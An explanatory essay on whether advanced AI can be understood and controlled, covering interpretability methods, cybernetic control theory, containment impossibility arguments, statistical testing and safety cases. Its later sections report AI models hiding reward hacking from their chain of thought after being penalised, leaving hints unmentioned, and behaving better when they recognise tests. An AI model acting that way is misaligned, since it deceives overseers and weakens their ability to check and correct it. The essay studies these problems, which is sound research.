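Both papers come close to this position when they recommend explanations for particular purposes or of the parts that matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept it too. They would have researchers set safety objectives and check a model against them directly, without first working out its mechanism. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Such a pattern is also a short summary of a huge network, so it too could fail in rare cases. Their size argument is therefore no reason to prefer this approach to mechanistic interpretability, which can also aim to answer one question at a time. Experiments are needed to find out which approach gives more reliable answers.

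Someone still has to think of the right question. An inspector who confirms that the dose never exceeds ten units may not think to ask whether the system recommends ten units to patients who need none. A broad question such as "Will it ever cause serious harm?" would cover more, but the inspector would have to specify what counts as harm in situations that nobody has listed.

A short answer can also be very hard to find. Whether the password program ever outputs "yes" can be answered in one word, but an inspector who could only send it messages would need about 2⁹⁹⁹ attempts on average to find the password. If the inspector could read the code, they might see within minutes that the program compares each message with a stored string.

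## What attempts to simplify trained neural networks have found

A trained neural network's file contains only weights, so an inspector won't find a line of code that compares a message with a stored password. Researchers have still worked out what parts of some networks compute. Their successes and failures are better evidence of how far trained networks can be simplified than any argument based on the file's size.

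### How a transformer stores what it computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the existing lists. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this as

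*H*′_*k* = *H*_(*k*−1) + Attn_*k*(*H*_(*k*−1)),  *H*_*k* = *H*′_*k* + MLP_*k*(*H*′_*k*),

where *H*_*k* contains all the lists after layer *k*. The weights determine what the attention step and the MLP do, and they stay fixed after training. The activations are the numbers that the network calculates for one particular input, so they change with every prompt.

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which combines its inputs into a single number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated ideas, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more features of its input than it has neurons. It can do this by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little because only a few features matter for any one input.

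### Better explanations give shorter proofs

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove things about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on very small transformers, each with one attention step and no MLP. They trained 151 models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models got 99.92% of sequences right.

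The models all worked in much the same way. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. In the sequence 7, 12, 50, 30, the 50 gets tens of billions of times as much weight as the 30, so the model outputs 50. If the 30 were a 49, the 50 would get only about 3.4 times its weight.

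Each proof combines a calculation on a model's weights with a general mathematical argument showing that the result is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the attention step takes a weighted average. To show that the model is right about the sequence 7, 12, 50, 30, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, and with copies of a single number in the other places, such as 7, 7, 50, 30 and 12, 12, 50, 30. Still shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation, including that the weight on a number hardly depends on the last number.

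| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring the fact that some terms barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first of these proofs has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that tries every sequence takes only a few lines. Counting operations instead measures how much work an explanation saves, which is closer to what people want from one. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length guaranteed better performance for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

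Researchers can therefore compare explanations by the proofs they lead to, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends doing this for any network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to settle a disagreement about networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a few objects. Its more complete explanation gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. It treated the MLP as a way of approximating an integral, and so obtained a useful limit on the error for all inputs in time proportional to the number of weights.

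### Unexplained noise

The proof that uses the whole explanation guarantees only 70.2% accuracy, although the models' actual accuracy is 99.92%. The difference comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof has to allow for the largest drop in accuracy that these could cause.

The irregularities are tiny. The main pattern in the table of numbers that determines attention is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But this table is the product of four matrices. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately and allows for the worst combination of the four errors gives a limit on the total error that is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is useless.

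If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is usually around 10 in either direction, but it could be as large as 100. Someone who can't explain why the errors mostly cancel has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists, and that larger networks will have the same problem at every layer.

Physicists deal with this kind of noise by describing what is typical, so they can ignore cases like air crowding into one corner of a box. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to networks with random weights. They estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it, by calculating the averages, correlations and finer statistics of the activations layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this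 was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

These networks were untrained, so they contained only noise. A trained network mixes noise with structure, and an estimate that treats some of that structure as noise could be badly wrong. The method also lacks the certainty of a proof.

The other obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations in many layers with one set of features. On a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. Much of the error arose where several features affected the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps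 helped. With this training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder had recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

### Training networks with few connections

If superposition makes networks hard to read, one option is to train a network that has little opportunity to use it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first and gradually fewer as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each neuron connected to only a few others.

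Researchers tested sparse models, in which most weights are zero, on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used software to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other component was held at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

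The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because they predicted a failure they had not yet seen.

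When the total number of weights in the sparse models was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, since training had more possible connections to choose from. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

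They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models, so that either can take over partway through a calculation. They call these results preliminary.

### Circuits that reach the answer in a different way

Jacob Drori repeated the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, using models trained on simple English stories. He also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits and that these circuits looked interpretable. But he argued that many of them did not show how the full model did the task.

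In one test of software that finds circuits by deleting a model's other components, about 10 components were enough to continue sentences of the form "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori then used the software to look for a circuit that continued the sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model never behaved in this nonsensical way, but deleting components produced a circuit of about 30 that did so more than 95% of the time.

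Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the final pronoun has to match the first name. The sentences used to find the circuit always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names were of the same sex, so it did not rely on this shortcut. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs found a circuit that met his target. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong when both names were of the same sex.

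Some of this may be due to Drori's own choices. He set deleted components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. He later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun might then have had about 100 components. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit from the full model ruined the model's performance on the task. This shows that the circuit's components matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as they do alone. Drori sees his results as a criticism of the search method, not of sparse training.

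*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that match only a model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. Drori's circuits for same-sex names fail to match even the outputs, but only on sentences outside the set used to find them. Gauderis and colleagues propose looking for the shortest explanation that keeps the error for each component it describes within a set limit. This makes it much harder for an explanation to pass if it reaches the model's outputs through different steps, but somebody still has to choose the inputs on which to measure the error.

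*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 study, examines weights across the whole range of training text instead of on chosen tasks. A language model wrote a short account of when a particular weight matters, and software checked the account on text that the language model had not used. This produced satisfactory accounts for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% of those in two dense ones. So sparse training makes weights easier to interpret even without the search method that Drori criticised. But most weights had no satisfactory account, either because the language model failed to find one or because their roles have no short description.

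### Attribution graphs

Sparse training requires a new model. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to study models that people already use. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to its next word:

1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs. It has millions of features, but only a few are active for any one input. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
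2. For a chosen prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones and the answer, and remove the weak links.
4. They label the remaining features, then test the account by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

When researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had worked out the state as an intermediate step instead of simply recalling a memorised answer.

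The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did. Without corrections, the replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The corrections make the two agree on a given prompt, but they have no interpretation, and their size measures how much the features missed. The graphs also don't explain why the attention step drew on some tokens rather than others. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

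Later work has questioned how stable the features are. Ladner and Althoff studied replacement networks for five small open models, including GPT-2, and listed the 20 most active features for each sentence. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap between the lists was equivalent to 11 to 18 shared features, depending on the model and the type of replacement. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was equivalent to only 5 to 14. In their example, a small change in wording changed the features for a request about growing a culture from "cultivating a pathogen" to "workplace culture", so a safety inspector who relied on the labels would have stopped the first request and allowed the second.

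Some of this may come from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes, so its own computation may have changed too. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's replacement networks to stay close to the original under such changes, which lowered their upper bound on its error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain. Ladner and Althoff did not test Anthropic's replacement networks, which are much larger.

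### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

GPT-2's smallest version has 144 units called attention heads. They have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so nobody can test them all to find the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest subset that can still do a given task. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham examined whether a faster method could find the smallest circuit in any network. They proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no fast general method exists unless P equals NP. Some versions are probably harder still. For many versions, accepting an approximate answer or restricting the size of the circuit doesn't help.

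Some more modest goals are easy, such as finding a working circuit that contains at least one part it needs. Suppose someone lines up the heads and removes more and more of them from one end. The full network does the task and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single head makes it fail. By repeatedly halving the range, they can find such a head among 144 with about eight tests. The circuit just before that point works and needs that head, though it may contain many others it doesn't need.

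Thompson simplified his evolved chip by disabling parts one at a time and keeping each change that did no harm. This method usually gives a smaller circuit, but it can stop too early when two components cancel each other out, because removing either one alone does harm even though removing both would not.

The hardness results cover all possible networks, including ones built to be difficult, so they don't show that the circuits in trained networks are hard to find. But they mean a researcher can rarely be sure that a circuit is the smallest possible. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs and is minimal in one of several senses. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), such methods still work only on small models.

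### Laws of training

A gas can be usefully described without tracking its individual molecules, and the same kind of description may be possible for trained networks. Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such a theory is beginning to emerge. They point out that researchers can measure every weight and activation and know exactly how training changes them, so the difficulty is complexity and not lack of access. They expect this theory, which they call "learning mechanics", to predict aggregate quantities in typical cases.

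Some laws of neural network training already work well. Two of the settings in training are the size of each step (the learning rate) and the number of examples used for each step (the batch size). If engineers double both and take half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same path. The two settings then act almost as one, like the combinations of parameters that govern diffusion. Engineers can also find a good learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less computation to train, and use it for a wide one if they scale the network's other settings correctly.

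Another law describes how a trained network arranges the images it has learned to classify. In its last hidden layer, images of the same class cluster tightly together, and the centres of the clusters are equally far apart. The centres of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. This holds for networks with very different weights, and mathematicians can partly derive it from how training penalises errors and large weights.

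Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and they warn that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no known simple law. The successes are therefore a selected sample, as in the study of complex systems generally. They also think that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology.

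An aggregate law is also little help in predicting exceptions. For example, a curve that accurately predicts a model's average error can't show which one request in a million will produce a dangerous answer.

Descriptions at a level between single features and whole networks might be more useful. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared workspace in language models. In psychology, a workspace is a small store whose contents are available to many separate mental processes. If much of a model's reasoning passes through something similar, people could follow that reasoning without tracing every connection. They would still miss whatever the model did without using the workspace.

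### Chains of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text is the most convenient summary of a model's computation because it is short and in ordinary language, but nothing guarantees that it describes what the model did.

Anthropic's attribution graphs showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had probably learned this explanation from human text, separately from the method it used.

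In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

A chain of thought is more informative when the model needs it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write out intermediate results and read them back. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor on such tasks. The questions with hints were easier, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down.

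This advantage may not last. A more capable model can do more within its layers, and training can change what the text reveals. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its chain of thought mentioned cheating on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI says that it is harder to tell what GPT-6 Astra is doing from its chains of thought than it was with earlier models. The text is still useful evidence, but researchers have to measure its value again for each new model.

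### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

These mixed results have divided researchers over what to aim for. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

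One reason was that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method, a linear probe, when the team tried to detect harmful requests earlier that year. Sparse autoencoders describe activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, while a linear probe looks for one direction in the activations. The team also argued that without an outside test, researchers can easily fool themselves with explanations that only look convincing, which is what Drori later found with circuits. And they thought powerful AI might arrive before anyone had fully explained how networks work.

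Nanda's team gave an example of how partial understanding of a model can be useful. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers worried that the model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. They found patterns of activity linked to this awareness, suppressed them, and checked whether the model behaved worse. They could do this without a complete account of the model because they only needed to change one property and measure the effect.

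Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, replied the same month by defending ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand networks completely. He argued that some of the most important questions, such as whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, are hard to settle from behaviour. He compared mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a program as it runs instead of guessing from what it prints. He also expected real understanding to carry over to future systems better than a collection of techniques for current ones. He thought the ambitious programme had good measures of progress, such as the size of circuits and whether a task depends on them.

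Drori's results weaken that last claim, since a circuit can be small and do the task but misrepresent the model. But Gao's case for needing the debugger doesn't depend on those particular measures. The pragmatic programme has a similar weakness, because a stand-in task may leave out the rare behaviour people worry about.

Neither side has won the argument since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists six approaches that researchers are now pursuing, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones. Others include studying how mechanisms form during training, having models explain themselves, and automating the search. The survey warns that partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence.

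The technical results from 2026 favour a version of the ambitious programme that designs networks to be understandable instead of decoding whatever training produces. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver, a program that checks logical claims, to test explanations of how models handle quotation marks and brackets. The method worked on small models, but in a modified model the size of GPT-2, the explanation he extracted for brackets was exact only if it included all 144 attention heads, so it simplified nothing. A circuit he constructed for quotation marks passed with three connections. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". Gao's sparse models follow the same strategy, but for now it produces explanations of models far less capable than the ones people most need to understand.

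## Whether control requires a complete model

If nobody can fully explain the most capable AI models, it matters whether people need a full explanation to control them. Two well-known results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seem to bear on this. One concerns how many responses a controller needs, and the other what information it needs about the system it controls.

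### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A disturbance is anything that would push a system away from the state its controller is meant to maintain. Suppose cold weather would leave a room 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees below the target temperature, and a heater can add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. The table shows how far from the target the room ends up.

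| Weather's effect | Heater off | Low (+2) | Medium (+4) | High (+6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

With all four settings, the controller can always reach the target. If the heater has only "off" and "medium", the room will sometimes be at the target and sometimes two degrees below it, and no strategy can reduce this to a single outcome.

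The law applies when no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so *r* responses can produce it for at most *r* disturbances. With *d* disturbances, at least *d*/*r* different outcomes remain. In bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least log₂ *d* − log₂ *r*.

People may still be able to control a machine that can do more things than they have responses for, because the condition about columns often fails. A circuit breaker cuts the current whatever the fault is, so one response handles thousands of faults. People can also remove disturbances beforehand, as insulation does, or accept a wider range of outcomes. If two degrees below the target is comfortable, a heater with two settings is good enough. Only disturbances that need different responses therefore matter under the law, however complicated their source.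 A breaker still has to trip in time, and an off switch for an AI is useful only if people notice the problem before the harm is done.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The paper's theorem is much narrower than its title, which suggests that a controller needs something like an internal copy of whatever it controls.

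Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. If a regulator's responses to one state sometimes led to outcome A and sometimes to B, always choosing whichever outcome was more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not be one of the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator uses only one of them.

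The "model" is only this rule that matches responses to states. For the heated room, it is a four-line list. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response also counts as a model. The theorem doesn't cover regulators that are merely good enough. Its measure of success also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is desirable, so a heater that held a room at exactly 40 degrees would get a perfect score.

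John Wentworth, who also works on natural latents, is among the critics who think the title claims too much. In 2021 he proposed a version of the theorem that comes closer to supporting it. In his version, the regulator has to store information about a system before it receives one of many possible goals. If those goals are varied enough, it has to store everything its observations reveal about the system's state. A regulator with one fixed goal can store much less.

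A simple thermostat has one fixed goal and acts on a single bit, which records whether its sensor is colder than the set temperature. An exact record of the air in a 50-cubic-metre room would take about 2.5 × 10²⁹ bits. The thermostat doesn't need to predict the molecules' paths, because it responds to the cooling itself, whether the weather or an open door caused it.

Whoever installs the thermostat still needs to know, for example, that the heater warms the room and that a lamp next to the sensor would distort its reading. The thermostat also can't prevent every error, because it acts only after the temperature has changed. The delay does no harm in a room that cools slowly, but correcting errors afterwards is a poor way to control a system whose first error could be disastrous.

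### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

Some writers argue that nobody can control advanced AI because nobody can predict it. Wolfram makes an argument of this kind in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* quotes at length. It has four steps:

1. A capable AI carries out irreducible computations.
2. Nobody can foresee everything that an irreducible process will do.
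3. Any fixed set of rules for the AI will therefore have consequences that its writers did not expect.
4. So no set of rules can guarantee that AI will behave as people want.

The first premise is plausible, but nobody has proved that even rule 110 is irreducible. The second is true of any irreducible process, but control requires only that certain properties hold. The step that limited every insulin dose to ten units works regardless of what the network before it computes, and Wolfram himself thinks that irreducible systems have predictable aspects. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the argument's third step, because unexpected consequences aren't always unwanted. For example, someone who uses a thermostat doesn't expect most of the air's movements, but they don't mind them as long as the temperature is right.

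Wolfram was about to let ChatGPT run whatever code it wrote on his computer when he realised that this was probably a bad idea. He could have forbidden it to modify any file, and a computer can enforce that rule without anyone predicting what the code will do. But Wolfram points out that the rule would also prevent a lot of useful work. It would have this drawback even if the code were easy to predict.

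Walker asked whether irreducibility rules out a mathematical definition of alignment, which means making an AI act as people intend. Wolfram said yes, but his main reason was that different people and cultures aspire to different things. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single definition, but it has nothing to do with irreducibility. He suggests drawing up a couple of hundred possible principles, such as "an AI must always have an owner", for people to choose from. One reader complained that Wolfram had just explained why such a framework would fail. The complaint is fair if the principles are meant as a guarantee, but Wolfram expects people to regret some of their choices and protest against them a few years later.

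### The proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, base a similar conclusion on the halting problem. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Their argument is:

1. A superintelligent machine can run any program that a universal Turing machine can, and its input can be as complex as the state of the world.
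2. Containing it requires an algorithm that decides, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
3. No such algorithm exists.
4. So nobody can contain a superintelligent machine.

Their proof of the third step is sound and works like the proof of Rice's theorem. It uses a program that runs any chosen Turing machine and harms people only if that machine halts, so an algorithm that always detected the harm would solve the halting problem.

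The second premise is much weaker, because it requires the controller never to run a harmful program or block a harmless one. Running only programs proven harmless would block some harmless ones, so Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as containment, though most people would welcome it.

The impossibility argument also applies a result about all possible programs to the one program that somebody builds. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, an essay sympathetic to the argument, gives the standard objection that people build reliable calculators even though no algorithm can tell, for every possible system, whether it will behave like one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of such questions with the busy beaver problem, mentioning about 40 five-state machines that nobody had been able to settle. Their example now illustrates the objection too, because a proof completed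 in 2024 settled every five-state machine even though the general problem remains undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers could build a system that is easy to check. They accept that formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers. But they think a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would be written in a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the whole world as its input, and because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change.

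The point about languages is weak, since people can use a language that allows uncheckable programs without writing one. A much better question is whether a system could be easy to check and still help with an epidemic, but the theorem doesn't settle it. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can prove a new phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people reasonably use their phones anyway. They conclude that computability theory can't establish whether such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. It rules out only a general method that guarantees zero risk.

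Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, goes further and defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Nobody controls the temperature of a room by that standard. Haider also argues that an AI can't consistently follow the order "Disobey this order", but keeping an AI safe doesn't require giving that order. Haider concludes that, in practice, people should manage the risk and accept a small error rate. This is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the impossibility proofs, since the same advice is sensible for bridges and aircraft.

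### Properties that are hard to state

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* argues more carefully that controlling an AI requires people to predict only some aspects of its behaviour. According to the essay, trying to give the AI good values doesn't remove this requirement, because developers can find out which values a trained system has only by predicting what it will do or by running it, which could be dangerous. For example, people can train a model by rating its answers, but they don't know in advance whether what the model learns will carry over to new situations.

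The essay accepts the objection about calculators but argues that the burden of proof falls on the developers, and suggests they would have to show that the AI will never run arbitrary programs. This asks for too much, because a laptop with no network connection can run arbitrary programs but still can't send an email. But the essay is right that nobody knows whether a system can be flexible enough to be generally intelligent and still constrained enough for its makers to predict.

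Generality makes control harder mainly because the properties people care about become hard to state. A limit on an insulin dose is a number, whereas "harm" depends on the circumstances. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof avoids this difficulty by giving the machine an operation called HarmHumans(). Real actions have no such label, and the same email may harm one recipient but not another.

A reader of the Wolfram interview argued that moral judgements can easily be broken into parts. The reader's example was that speaking loudly is normally acceptable, but not in a library, unless the library has invited the speaker to talk about a new book and there is no microphone. Yet each added circumstance can reverse the answer, so a rule written before anyone thought of the invitation would get the case wrong. Wolfram says ethics lacks the separability that scientists are used to, which in Simon's terms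 means it isn't nearly decomposable. Another reader replied that engineers and social scientists also face countless variables and still estimate which option is best on average. Such estimates are useful for ordinary decisions, but people can learn little about a rare catastrophe from an average.

People can check properties such as "the AI never modifies a file", but these only stand in for the property they want. An AI that obeyed every such rule could still do harm by giving someone convincing but wrong advice. A guarantee therefore covers only what somebody thought to include, though this doesn't make control impossible.

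OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have suggested limiting the AI instead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would adjust them as safety techniques improve. In Ashby's terms, this would reduce the disturbances the controller faces rather than add to its responses.

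The proposal needs a measure of ability. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a large increase in what a system can do.

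### Three million clean tests

People can also test a system without any theory of how it works. Suppose that it fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no trial fails. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million trials if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does.

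Three million trials are feasible for short questions that software can mark. If each task takes an hour, the trials need about 340 years of running time, although many copies can run at once. Somebody also has to recognise a failure when it happens. Even a failure rate of one in a million could mean 100 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million requests daily.

This method works for any system, however little people understand it. But the trials must resemble the system's actual use, and they must be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one question don't count as a thousand trials.

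Suppose a system fails on 10% of requests of one unusual kind and on no others. If one test in a million is of that kind, the failure rate in testing is one in ten million, and three million tests have about a 74% chance of all being clean. If 1% of real requests are of that kind, the failure rate in use is one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times as high. The program with a secret password is a more extreme case, since testing it with millions of random messages would reveal nothing wrong.

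New uses can change the conditions in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. The new tests should catch similar failures, but they are weaker evidence about failures that would appear only in still longer tasks.

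### Models that recognise tests

Testing is even less informative if the system can tell that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

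A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests, which suggests that the awareness had affected its behaviour. A model need not be trying to deceive anyone to behave this way, because training may have taught it to act differently in situations that look like tests.

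According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in 2026 that awareness of tests might weaken the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was aligned. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track whether their models recognise tests.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the bound from the 3/*n* rule. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of them. Only 300,000 of three million tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, none of them provide this evidence, and running more tests doesn't help. Researchers then need other evidence, such as records of real use or partial explanations of what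 happens inside the model.

### Safety cases

Developers increasingly combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, as safety-critical industries already do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition allows for some remaining risk, but it requires the developer to say where the argument applies, which nobody did for the CPDO ratings.

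A safety case doesn't need a full explanation of the system. For instance, a developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it tries to do. This requires evidence about the model's abilities but hardly any about its internal workings. Once models become capable enough, this argument no longer works, and the developer has to show that the safeguards would hold or that the model can be trusted.

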